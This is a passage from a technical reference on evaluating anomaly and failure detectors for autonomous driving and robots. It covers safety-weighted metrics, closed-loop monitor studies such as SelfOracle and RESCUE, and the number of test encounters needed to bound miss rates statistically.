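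A classifier always mislabels a new class, but a wrong label isn't always dangerous. A car that mistakes a sofa for a parked vehicle will still brake for it, so $e_k$ should include only errors that affect the driving. The miss rate also has to be measured on those errors, because a detector that catches 90% of debris is of little use if the car would drive into the remaining 10%.

The formula leaves out false alarms, so a detector that raised an alarm on every frame would have an expected harm of zero. False alarms need their own weight. If B raised 50 more false alarms than A over the same 100 encounters, B would still be the better choice as long as each one had a weight below (6.72 − 2.08)/50 ≈ 0.09, or about a tenth of the weight of a missed piece of debris.

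### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that keep the benefits and costs of an alarm apart. They assign each input a safety return $R^S$, which adds up the safety scores of everything that happens afterwards, and a mission return $R^M$, which does the same for progress. With $f$ as the perception model, $m$ as the monitor and $f^*$ as a perfect model, the measures over $n$ test inputs are

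$$\text{safety gain}=\frac1n\sum_i\big(R^S_{(f,m)}(x_i)-R^S_f(x_i)\big),$$

$$\text{residual hazard}=\frac1n\sum_i\big(R^S_{f^*}(x_i)-R^S_{(f,m)}(x_i)\big),$$

$$\text{availability cost}=\frac1n\sum_i\big(R^M_f(x_i)-R^M_{(f,m)}(x_i)\big).$$

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor. In the simplest version, an error without an alarm has a safety return of 0 and every other outcome has a safety return of 1. The 100 foggy frames discussed earlier included 15 errors with an alarm, 5 errors without one and 25 needless alarms, so the safety gain is 0.15, the residual hazard is 0.05 and the availability cost is 0.25.

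That version still treats all errors alike. Guerin and colleagues object that mistaking a "speed limit 30" sign for a "speed limit 20" sign is much less severe than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The returns can reflect this difference, but someone has to define them.

The definition can completely change how a monitor is rated. In one of their tests, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars in front of a simulated car on a city street. An emergency brake stops the car when the object detector reports a pedestrian in a danger zone ahead. The monitor also stops the car, either when the image loses contrast or when the detector's boxes appear implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran the scene 53 times with twelve kinds of image fault, such as smoke and sun flare.

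| What the returns measure | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the object detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor detected about three quarters of the errors with little apparent downside, but it prevented only half of the accidents. Availability fell by 80% because a single false alarm ended the run and all the remaining frames were lost. A real car could start again after a false alarm, so its loss of availability would probably be smaller.

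Another test shows that a false alarm can itself be dangerous. A drone that has lost its position looks for a landing place in a camera image, and a monitor can reject the candidates. If the monitor rejects a good place and no other is available, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed 81% of the hazard when judged by the bad candidates it rejected, but only 34% when judged by where the drone would finally have landed.

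### An out-of-distribution detector scored by residual hazard

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied the three measures to an OOD detector for aircraft. They trained an object detector to find the runway in images of a landing approach, and it got 20.2% of 2,212 simulated test images wrong. They then compared three monitors:

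- a position check, which rejects images taken outside the approved range of positions and angles
- an OOD detector, which rejects images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges
- a failure detector, which rejects outputs unlike those of correct detections in training

The last two columns are this reference's own calculation.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Errors caught |
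|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position check | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 23% |
| OOD detector | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 20% |
| Failure detector | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 48% |

Rejecting 19.1% of the images at random would catch 19.1% of the errors on average, so the OOD detector was hardly better than chance on these images. The failure detector caught about as many errors while rejecting just over half as many images.

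On artificially corrupted images, the OOD detector removed far more of the hazard than the failure detector, but often by rejecting nearly every image. With the lightest level of noise, it left no residual hazard because it rejected 99.8% of the images, about two thirds of which the object detector had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues find this acceptable because such faults are rare, but they still conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

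*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the same three measures to a monitor of a car's perception. Dario and colleagues, however, used the simplest version, which weights every wrong image equally. A slightly misplaced runway box counts as much as a missing one, so their results measure failure detection more than danger.

### Weights for distance, collision course and time

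Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, calculate a weight for each object from its position and movement. They use its distance $d$ from the vehicle, the closest distance $r$ at which it will pass if neither changes speed or direction, and the time $t$ until it does. Each of these gives a score between 0 and 1. For distance, the score is

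$$\kappa_d=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{d^2}{D_{\max}^2}\Big),$$

where $D_{\max}$ is a limit chosen by the user. The scores $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_t$ have the same form with limits $R_{\max}$ and $T_{\max}$. The object's overall weight is

$$\kappa=1-(1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t).$$

Safety-weighted recall is then the total weight of the detected objects, calculated from the detector's own estimates of position and speed, divided by the total weight of all real objects. Safety-weighted precision penalises phantom objects more if they would seem dangerous, and a weighted average precision combines the two. With the invented weights from the first example in place of $\kappa$, weighted recall would be 66% for detector A and 90% for detector B.

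They tested nine detectors on cars in nuScenes, with 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a detected car had to be within half a metre of the real one, the weighted ranking differed from the ordinary ranking in 567 combinations. With a looser limit of four metres, it differed in 1,425.

These counts make the effect look larger than it is, because a swap between two nearly equal detectors can change a ranking. Ceccarelli and Montecchi published a combination for a matching limit of two metres, which they picked for its large differences. The best detector by ordinary average precision fell to fourth place, but the first four were within 0.8 points of one another. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.88, by this reference's calculation.

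The weights can also differ little between a hazard and a harmless object. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second towards a chain across its lane, 24 metres ahead, and a plastic bag lies level with the chain but 3 metres to the side. With limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, which Ceccarelli and Montecchi use in an example, the chain has a weight of 1 and the bag a weight of 0.999. With tighter limits of 25 metres, 5 metres and 2 seconds, the bag still has a weight of 0.66. The model has no term for what the object is, so a bag in the lane would count as much as a concrete block.

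A fixed distance limit can also give too little weight to early detection. The car in the fog example needed about 29 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. With a limit of 30 metres, an object that far away gets a distance score of only 0.07, so the other two scores must be high to compensate.

### Metrics based on the planned path

Another way to measure the importance of a miss is to see whether it changes where the vehicle would go. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a planner, a model that predicts the vehicle's path from a map and the objects around it. They run it once with the true objects $o^*$ and once with the detected objects $o$. Their metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), adds up the differences between the two predictions over the next few seconds:

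$$\text{PKL}=\sum_{0<\Delta<T}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta}\mid o)\big).$$

Here $p(x_{t+\Delta})$ is the probability that the planner assigns to each possible position at time $t+\Delta$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. A perfect detector has a PKL of 0.

For a simplified example, suppose the planner chooses only between stopping and driving on. With the chain in its input, it gives a 90% probability to stopping. If the detector misses the chain, that falls to 10%, and the divergence is

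$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.9}\approx1.76.$$

If the detector misses the bag on the verge instead, the planner's probabilities don't change and the divergence is 0. No one has to choose weights for the two objects. But PKL measures how much the plan changes, so a needless stop can score as high as a miss that causes a crash. The divergence is also 1.76 if the road is clear and a phantom obstacle makes the planner stop.

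When Philion and colleagues removed cars from the planner's input, PKL rose more for cars that were close or fast. The nuScenes detection score, the dataset's usual metric, stayed about the same. For scenes on which the two metrics disagreed, the researchers also asked online workers which of two sets of detection errors was more dangerous. The workers agreed with PKL in 79% of 730 answers. But the errors were artificial, and some comments suggested not every worker had understood the task.

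In *Object criticality for safer navigation* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024), PKL changed the ranking of detectors much more clearly than the paper's own weights did. On ten nuScenes sequences, the lidar-based detector REG had a higher average precision than the camera-based FCOS3D (0.45 against 0.32) but a worse median PKL (22.7 against 0.99, where lower is better). One reason is that PKL also depends on the estimated size, direction and speed of each object.

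They then kept every box that would be highly critical if it were real, even when REG had little confidence in it. This brought back a bus that REG had detected but discarded. But on average it also brought back many phantom objects, and the median PKL rose to 27.3. A developer who minimised PKL would therefore have rejected a change that may have prevented a collision with the bus. Ceccarelli and Montecchi stress that PKL doesn't show whether a path is safe, and that researchers who propose weighted metrics have rarely shown that using them makes driving safer.

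PKL would need changes before it could score anomaly detection. The planner by Philion and colleagues learned from ordinary traffic, so it may not react to a chain in its path as a careful driver would. Its input also contains the outlines of objects but not their classes, so it can't treat a cardboard box differently from a concrete block of the same size.

### Zones derived from the vehicle's motion

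In *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022) use a boundary instead of graded weights. They calculate all the positions, directions and speeds from which the car and another vehicle could still collide before the car has stopped, allowing for any steering and acceleration within set limits. Only objects inside this zone count, and they all count equally. The calculation ignores kerbs and other traffic, so the zone may be larger than necessary, but under its assumptions it includes every vehicle that could collide with the car.

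They tested the zone on false alarms, which can cause sudden braking and a collision from behind. A detector reported 4,644 phantom vehicles on nuScenes, of which 35 were in the zone. A circle around the car, with a radius based on its stopping distance, contained 305, so the choice of zone changed the number of dangerous errors almost ninefold.

Topan and colleagues left missed objects to future work, but the principle suits anomalies because it doesn't depend on an object's class. Their car reacts after half a second and brakes at 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needs about 19 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 67 metres from 20. A chain 50 metres ahead would count only at the higher speed. The zone would still weight a bag and a chain in the same place equally.

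### Danger in anomaly benchmarks

Anomaly benchmarks for driving mostly deal with danger by limiting the area they score, as RoadObstacle21 and DriveOSS do, so objects inside the area get a weight of 1 and all others get 0. The component scores of Chan and colleagues still count a stuffed toy on the road as much as a tree stump, and none of the metrics Yan and colleagues use for DriveOSS accounts for danger.

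*Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that existing methods focus on whether a region differs from the training data and overlook how much it matters for driving. It proposes a detection method that takes the driving environment into account.

Two studies of unusual movements in traffic compare anomaly scores with danger directly. In one, *Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Guillen-Perez (2026) trained a model on expert human driving and tested whether it gave higher anomaly scores to events that simple rules had identified as safety-critical. The AUROC was 76.6%. The positive class is safety-critical events, so a detector gains nothing by flagging unusual but harmless ones. However, the result depends on how well the rules identify danger, and Guillen-Perez says the model also finds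 risky behaviour that such rules overlook.

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (2026) calculates the rank correlation between anomaly scores and signs of danger such as a short time to collision or a small gap between vehicles. It also uses these correlations to choose how to compute the anomaly score, so they aren't an independent test of that score. A camera benchmark could calculate similar correlations for unknown objects if it recorded their positions and the vehicle's speed.

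### Disputed weights and unknown frequencies

Any set of weights is a judgement, and a developer could choose weights that favour its own detector. But ordinary recall also involves a judgement, because it treats missing a bag on the verge as equal to missing a person in the lane, which few engineers would explicitly defend.

The exact weights often don't matter. In the example at the start of this section, A would leave less harm than B only if the weight of a roadside oddity were raised from 0.01 to above 0.30. At that weight, three or four missed bags on the verge would be as bad as one missed piece of debris in the lane. Publishing results for a range of weights shows which conclusions depend on the weights. Suppose a third detector, C, misses 20% of roadside oddities, 5% of debris and 15% of people.

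| Weight of a missed person | Harm, A | Harm, B | Harm, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.72 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 6.72 | 2.08 | 2.13 |
| 50 | 22.72 | 6.08 | 8.13 |

A is the worst of the three at every weight. C is better than B if a missed person is less than nine times as bad as missed debris, and B is better otherwise. If the people responsible can't agree whether the weight should be above or below nine, the test results don't show which of B and C is better.

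The frequencies are harder to defend, since no one knows how often a vehicle will meet an object that nobody has thought of. Crash and recall records help only in part. Waymo's 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers don't show how often its cars met such barriers, because the count also depends on how often the cars failed to avoid them. But frequency and weight enter the formula only as a product, so if people in unusual postures are ten times rarer than assumed, their share of the harm changes as it would if their weight were lowered from 10 to 1. The same kind of table can therefore cover both uncertainties, but only for types that someone has listed.

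*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that the same perception errors can get a different score with another planner, so scores from a planner are comparable only when the planner is the same. This is a serious drawback for a public ranking. It matters less to a manufacturer, which wants to know what a miss would do in its own vehicle, but the manufacturer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the planner. Zones do not depend on the planner as long as the vehicle reacts and brakes at least as well as the calculation assumes.

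### Separate results for each class of hazard

A single harm figure can hide a poor result on one type of hazard behind good results on others. A detector that misses 20% of people, 20% of roadside oddities and no debris would have a harm of 2.18, close to B's 2.08, even though it misses people twice as often as B. Topan and colleagues also object that weighted scores can compare perception systems but can't show whether any is good enough.

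A benchmark can avoid both problems by first reporting the miss rate for each class of hazard at one common threshold, together with the false alarm rate. A manufacturer can then set a maximum miss rate for each class. If the maximum for people in the lane were 15%, A would fail however well it did on unusual roadside objects, while B and C would pass. The weighted sum would be useful only for choosing between B and C.

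The classes should reflect the harm a collision would cause as well as the type of object. A thin chain at bumper height and a chain lying flat on the road belong in different classes, and so do a cardboard box and a concrete block. Speed matters too, because an alarm 30 metres before an obstacle leaves enough room to stop at town speeds but not at motorway speeds. For each class and speed, the metric should therefore count a miss when the detector raised no alarm in time for the vehicle to avoid the collision.

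## Whether alarms coincide with failures in robots and simulated driving

Whether an alarm comes in time depends on what the vehicle would have done next. In a closed-loop test, the perception system drives a robot or a simulated car, so each output affects the next image. If the network makes an error on a bend, the car drifts off course, the next image looks less like the training images, and the error can grow until the car leaves the road. An alarm counts as correct if a crash, a lane departure or a failed task would have followed without it. The simplest way to test this is to record the alarm, ignore it and let the drive continue.

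Recorded drives are a poor substitute for letting a planner drive, because the car in the recording doesn't follow the plans under test. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) used nuScenes recordings to test monitors on four planners. The planners' paths entered a new collision every 26 to 45 seconds, far more often than any usable car would crash. At one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor RiskMonitor-G detected between 34% and 54% of these collision episodes, but many of the collisions might never have happened if the planners had been driving.

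### Unusual for which system?

In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers have no agreed definition of OOD data. They argue that roboticists should ask whether the whole robot can still do its task, and judge an unusual input by its effect on the robot's decisions.

Sinha and colleagues doubt that results on datasets of unfamiliar classes show how a detector will affect a robot in use. Their example is a delivery drone whose perception network misses objects it never trained on. A distant bird of an unfamiliar breed is unlikely to cause a collision, while a nearby tree could bring the drone down. The system's response to an alarm also matters, since a drone that lands whenever its monitor raises one might come down on a busy road. Like planner-based metrics, their approach has the drawback that results for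 one system may not hold for another.

### SelfOracle and its 72 simulated drives

Much of the later work on driving monitors builds on a test in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019). Three networks that steer from camera images drove on three tracks in the Udacity simulator, at up to 30 miles per hour. Each network drove every track once in normal conditions and seven times in changed ones, such as darkness, rain, snow and fog.

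The SelfOracle monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learned only from normal driving, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar scene. SelfOracle raises an alarm when the average error over recent frames exceeds a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate in normal conditions. An alarm counted as correct only if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended at least four seconds before the failure.

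The best version predicted 405 of 526 failures, or 77%. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of the safe windows in normal conditions and 11.9% of those in changed conditions. Its AUROC was 92.4%, but only 28% of its alarms in changed conditions preceded a failure, because safe windows were much more common. Another version had an AUROC of 91.5% but predicted only 10% of the failures. Its threshold was so strict that it never raised an alarm in normal conditions.

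The results also support Sinha and colleagues' argument. The three driving networks had the same training images, so the weather was equally far from the training data of each. Yet one network had 209 of the 526 failures, another had 196 and the third had 121. A detector that uses only the camera image cannot account for these differences between networks.

Surprisingly, SelfOracle did almost as well when it had to warn of failures about six seconds in advance. Stocco and Calzana suspect this is partly because the simulated weather built up gradually and affected most of each drive. SelfOracle may therefore have responded more to bad weather than to approaching failures.

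### Uncertainty, reconstruction and attention monitors

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared SelfOracle with three other kinds of monitor on recordings of 265 failures in the same simulator. A deep ensemble runs several driving networks, trained from different random starting points, and measures how much their steering angles differ. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much its output varies. ThirdEye uses attention maps, which show the parts of the image that most affect the steering.

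Some failures occurred in extreme weather or darkness, some in milder weather, and some in sunshine because the researchers had deliberately put faults into the driving network. The table gives the share of failures predicted, averaged over warning times of one to three seconds. The last column gives precision, averaged over all three groups.

| Monitor | Intended false alarm rate | Extreme conditions | Milder weather | Faulty network | Precision |
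|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 0.1% | 100% | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 0.1% | 100% | 92% | 95% | 79% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 1% | 96% | 83% | 95% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 1% | 95% | 84% | 57% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 5% | 94% | 75% | 95% | 24% |

SelfOracle did much worse when the driving network was at fault, probably because the images showed an ordinary sunny road. ThirdEye predicted nearly all of those failures, but fewer than half of its alarms were correct. Which detector is better therefore depends on why the car fails.

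The ensembles' lead is large, but the comparison favours them. Grewal and colleagues tried many settings for the ensembles and for dropout, and appear to have picked the best ones using the same failures they report. For the two older monitors, they used settings from earlier papers. The recordings also came from earlier work, so the networks in the ensemble weren't driving the car. They may have disagreed because the car was already in an odd position on the road. When the warning time increased from one second to three, the share of failures predicted fell from 100% to 84% for the 50-network ensemble and from 94% to 64% for SelfOracle.

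### Collisions in a complete driving system

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) retested SelfOracle on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, which has separate modules for perception, prediction, planning and control. In the CARLA simulator, Apollo encountered vehicles cutting in on a highway and crossing traffic at an intersection. The test drives resulted in 25 collisions on the highway and 92 at the intersection.

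With thresholds set to flag 5% of safe frames, SelfOracle flagged 31% of the frames in the last three seconds before a highway collision and 53% before an intersection collision. FusionMonitor, Cheng and colleagues' own monitor, uses signals from all four modules and flagged 47% and 76%, respectively. FusionMonitor had learned from labelled collisions in the same two scenarios, whereas SelfOracle was designed to learn from normal driving alone. Still, a car that is about to cut in can look ordinary to a camera, so a monitor that detects unusual images has little evidence of the danger.

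Counting collisions instead of frames can reverse the ranking of the monitors. When one flagged frame counted as a warning, SelfOracle warned of 97% of the highway collisions and FusionMonitor warned of 81%. When a warning required ten flagged frames in a row, SelfOracle's share fell to 12% and FusionMonitor's to 35%. A real car would need a rule like this, because it can't brake for every isolated flagged frame when 5% of safe frames trigger an alarm.

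### Nine faults in a simulated lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* covers a wider range of faults, using a simulated spacecraft landed by a trained network. It compares eight detectors on nine faults, with 20 flights per fault. Each fault begins a third of the way into the flight. For each fault, the table shows the detector with the highest AUROC and the number of steps between the start of the fault and that detector's first alarm. A delay of 334 steps means the detector never raised an alarm.

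| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensor noise | Time-series features | 99.9% | 0.1 steps |
| Sensor values dropping to zero | Time-series features | 99.8% | 0.9 |
| Sensor values shuffled in time | Time-series features | 99.9% | 0 |
| Sudden shift in sensor values | Density estimate | 99.7% | 0 |
| Delayed sensor values | Dynamics model | 69.7% | 323 |
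| Stuck engine control | Density estimate | 91.9% | 45 |
| Exaggerated movements | Dynamics model | 92.7% | 297 |
| Exaggerated movements, main engine only | Dynamics model | 63.6% | 334 |
| Movements that become exaggerated gradually | Dynamics model | 86.9% | 326 |

No detector is best for every fault. The dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and chosen action, has the highest average AUROC, at 87.4%. But it takes 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, because its alarm threshold is the highest score from a set of normal flights. The detector based on time-series features, such as averages and trends over a short window, has an average AUROC of 83.9% and takes 49 steps.

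To calculate AUROC, the benchmark compares each faulty flight with a normal one at the same point in the flight. One detector's score measures how quickly similar flights diverge, and it rises towards the end even in normal flights. This rise inflated the detector's AUROC to 90.1% when faulty flights were compared with their own earlier parts. When they were compared with normal flights at the same point, the AUROC was 53.9%.

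*OOD-RL-Bench* only partly tests closed-loop behaviour. It adds five of its faults by editing finished recordings, so the lander never reacted to them. Its labels mark when a fault began, not whether the landing failed, so an alarm about a harmless fault still counts as correct.

### Faults that persist over time

Independent noise, the first fault in the table, is nearly a solved problem, but it is also unrealistic. Nasvytis and colleagues made this criticism in 2024, as Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) report in *DEEDEE*. Many real anomalies persist, so the error at one moment is related to the error just before it. A sensor that reads too high now will probably still read too high a tenth of a second later. Nasvytis and colleagues therefore proposed tests with autoregressive noise, which in its simplest form is

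$$e_t=\varphi\,e_{t-1}+\eta_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the error at step $t$, $\varphi$ is the share that carries over from the previous step and $\eta_t$ is a new random part. With $\varphi=0$ the noise is independent. With $\varphi=0.95$ and the same overall spread, the typical change from one step to the next is only about 22% as large, since it shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$. A detector that looks for sudden jumps would find independent noise easily and could miss the persistent kind, even though a steady error is more likely to push a vehicle off course.

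Persistence also affects how testers should choose their data. Sinha and colleagues note that a perception model trains on shuffled images from many trips, while a car may drive through one kind of weather for a whole trip. Errors then occur close together, and several consecutive misses can cause a crash that a single miss would not.

Aljaafari and colleagues are more optimistic than *OOD-RL-Bench* that one detector can cover many faults. Their detector uses only each sensor signal's recent average and how closely its latest value resembles those just before it. They report accuracy about five percentage points higher than that of strong earlier detectors and suggest that different faults leave similar traces. *OOD-RL-Bench* did not include their detector, so the disagreement is unresolved.

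### When the robot acts on the alarm

A correct alarm can still be useless if nothing the robot does afterwards helps. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated robot arms controlled by two models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They saved the complete state of the simulation every few steps, then tried different responses from each saved state.

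One of the models failed in 66 of 481 tasks. The researchers counted 14 of those failures as recoverable, because they found a saved state from which the robot would probably have succeeded if it had carried on. The number rose to 34 when they added a scripted manoeuvre in which the arm pauses, sometimes lowers and releases the object, and backs away. But with a version of the model weakened by random errors in its movements, the manoeuvre cut the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

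They also calculated when it is worth stopping and starting the task again. The highest affordable false alarm rate can be written as

$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,s}{c},$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, $s$ is the average saving from stopping a failed run early and $c$ is the cost of stopping a good one. One monitor raises an alarm when the arm has made no progress for a while. For this monitor $p$ was 13.7% and $d$ was 87.9%. Measured in units of one restart, $s$ was about 0.09 and $c$ about 1.24, so $f^*$ was 1.0%. The monitor's actual false alarm rate was 7.25%, and the robot would have done better without it. Even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at the first step could afford only 2.0% to 3.3%, depending on the model and on when the false alarms came.

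AUROC barely showed this. Every failed run in the study ended at the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed steps had an AUROC of 100%. The no-progress monitor's AUROC fell from 97.9% to 63.7% when the researchers scored only the early part of each run.

These figures don't apply directly to vehicles, because a crash is much worse than a timeout. Suppose one trip in 10,000 would end in a crash, a monitor prevents 90% of these crashes, and preventing one justifies 1,000 needless stops. The monitor would then be worth using if it stopped needlessly on fewer than about 9% of trips. This assumes that stopping is safe, which it may not be on a motorway.

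### Comparisons with image benchmarks

None of these closed-loop studies tested ASH or ViM, which did well on ImageNet, so they provide no direct evidence on whether the best methods on ImageNet would also be best for robots and simulated driving. Even MSP doesn't fit most driving networks of this kind, because it needs class probabilities and a network that outputs a steering angle has none.

The closest comparison comes from Stocco and Calzana, who rebuilt the image check from an earlier tool, DeepRoad. The check measures how far an image lies from the training images in the features of a network trained on ImageNet. It predicted 33% of the failures, with slightly fewer false alarms than SelfOracle, which predicted 77%. But it reduces the features to three numbers per image, so a full nearest-neighbour score might do better. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a Mahalanobis score ranked sixth of the eight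 detectors, with an average AUROC of 64.9%, but it used the lander's position, speed and similar values instead of image features.

The driving tests also leave out unknown objects, such as a chain or a sofa in the lane. In the Udacity studies the car had to stay on the road in bad weather or with a faulty network, and in the Apollo study it collided with ordinary vehicles. Sinha and colleagues attribute the simplicity of such tests partly to inflexible simulators. Their examples of simple tests include changing day to night and swapping cups for bowls.

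In all of these driving studies, the monitor's alarms had no effect on the car, unlike in the simulated pedestrian test by Guerin and colleagues. There is even less evidence from physical vehicles. *MarMot* used a small physical rover, but the rover's failures came from artificially corrupted images, and the recent robot results described here all come from simulation. A physical car can't return to a saved state, so to measure the alarm's effect, a tester would have to repeat the same approach to a harmless foam obstacle many times, with the alarm connected to the brakes in half of the runs.

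## How much data it takes to show that rare anomalies are detected

A tester who repeatedly drives a car at a foam obstacle has to decide when to stop. If the alarm comes in time on each of the first 20 approaches, the detector may be excellent, or it may be one that misses one obstacle in ten, which would get through 20 independent approaches without a miss 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}\approx0.12$).

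### The bound for zero misses

If a detector misses a share $m$ of all encounters and the encounters are independent, the chance of no misses in $n$ encounters is $(1-m)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below a limit $m_0$, the tester needs enough encounters that a detector exactly at the limit would pass no more than 5% of the time:

$$(1-m_0)^n\le0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln(1-m_0)}\approx\frac{3}{m_0}.$$

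Showing a detection rate of at least 95% therefore takes 59 encounters without a miss. Showing at least 99% takes 299, and showing at least 99.9% takes 2,995.

Most detectors will miss something. With $k$ misses in $n$ encounters, the exact (Clopper-Pearson) upper limit $m_U$ is the miss rate at which $k$ or fewer misses would have only a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom nj m_U^{\,j}(1-m_U)^{n-j}=0.05.$$

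The table shows how many encounters a tester needs if the detector misses none, one or two.

| Misses | To show 95% detection | To show 99% | To show 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports tests of FAME, a monitor that checks a vehicle's perception for signs of failure, such as a nearby pedestrian suddenly vanishing from the output. FAME caught 29 of 31 failures that the perception system itself did not signal. That is 93.5%, but the exact lower confidence limit is only about 81%, by this reference's calculation. FAME also raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, for which the paper gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate of 3.6%, or about one scenario in 28.

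The tester must choose a row of the table before the test starts. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains this for ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise without any component fault. The standard uses the zero-event formula to set a test distance. If the vehicle behaves hazardously before covering that distance, it has failed, and the tester can't extend the drive to make up for it. Suppose a tester plans 299 encounters but continues to 473 after one miss. A detector that misses exactly 1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes intervals for software failure rates that stay valid no matter when the tester stops.

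The number of encounters needed also depends on the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate the sample size in advance. The inequality holds for averages of any bounded quantity, so it requires far more data than necessary for rare events. For a 1% limit on the miss rate and no observed misses, it requires 14,979 encounters instead of 299 (this reference's own calculation).

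### From encounters to kilometres

Testers on public roads have to wait for anomalies to turn up. Assuming a car encounters one every 10,000 km, it would have to drive about 3 million km to encounter 299 and about 30 million km to encounter 2,995.

In the RAND study *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to fatal crashes. US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles have no higher a death rate, a manufacturer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years.

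The same fleet would cover 3 million km in about a month, so showing that a detector catches 99% of anomalies takes much less driving than showing that a vehicle is safe. This advantage disappears if the claim is about one type of anomaly. If a car meets a chain across the road once in 10 million km, the fleet would have to drive about 3 billion km to meet 299 chains, which would take about 85 years.

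Measuring a rate takes more data than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. By the same formula, estimating a miss rate of 1% to within 20% requires about 96 misses, or about 9,600 encounters.

The acceptable miss rate depends on how often anomalies occur. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) sets separate limits on the two quantities, using a binomial interval for perception failures and a Poisson interval for the frequency of obstacles. If a manufacturer can accept one missed anomaly per million km, a miss rate of 1% is low enough when vehicles encounter one anomaly per 10,000 km, but the rate would have to be 0.1% at one encounter per 1,000 km.

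Somebody also has to find the anomalies that the detector missed, because its log contains no alarms for them. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated the cost of labelling enough data to support a related claim, that perception errors cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. Even on their most favourable assumptions, labelling the required 1.5 trillion frames by hand would cost 1.16 trillion euros. Automatic labelling is much cheaper, but a labelling model may miss the same objects as the detector.

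### Frames and encounters

Frames recorded during one approach to an obstacle are nearly alike, so a detector that misses the obstacle in one frame will probably miss it in the next.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each encounter supplies $b$ frames on average, $n$ frames are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(b-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The correlation $\rho$ is 0 if frames from one encounter are no more alike than frames from different encounters, and 1 if the detector gets either all or none of the frames in an encounter right.

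The lidar dataset DriveOSS has 3,759 test frames with anomalies, but Yan and colleagues recorded them in 16 sequences, about 235 per sequence. With $\rho=0.1$ the frames are equivalent to about 154 independent frames, with $\rho=0.5$ about 32, and with $\rho=1$ 16. A tester can estimate $\rho$ from how much the miss rate varies between sequences, but only roughly with 16 sequences.

The next table gives the 95% lower bound on the detection rate for a detector that misses nothing in the test data. The bounds are this reference's own calculation, based on the numbers of frames and sequences in DriveOSS and the numbers of images and scenes that Chan and colleagues list for three camera datasets.

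| Test set | Frames | Sequences or scenes | Bound if frames were independent | Bound if only sequences or scenes are |
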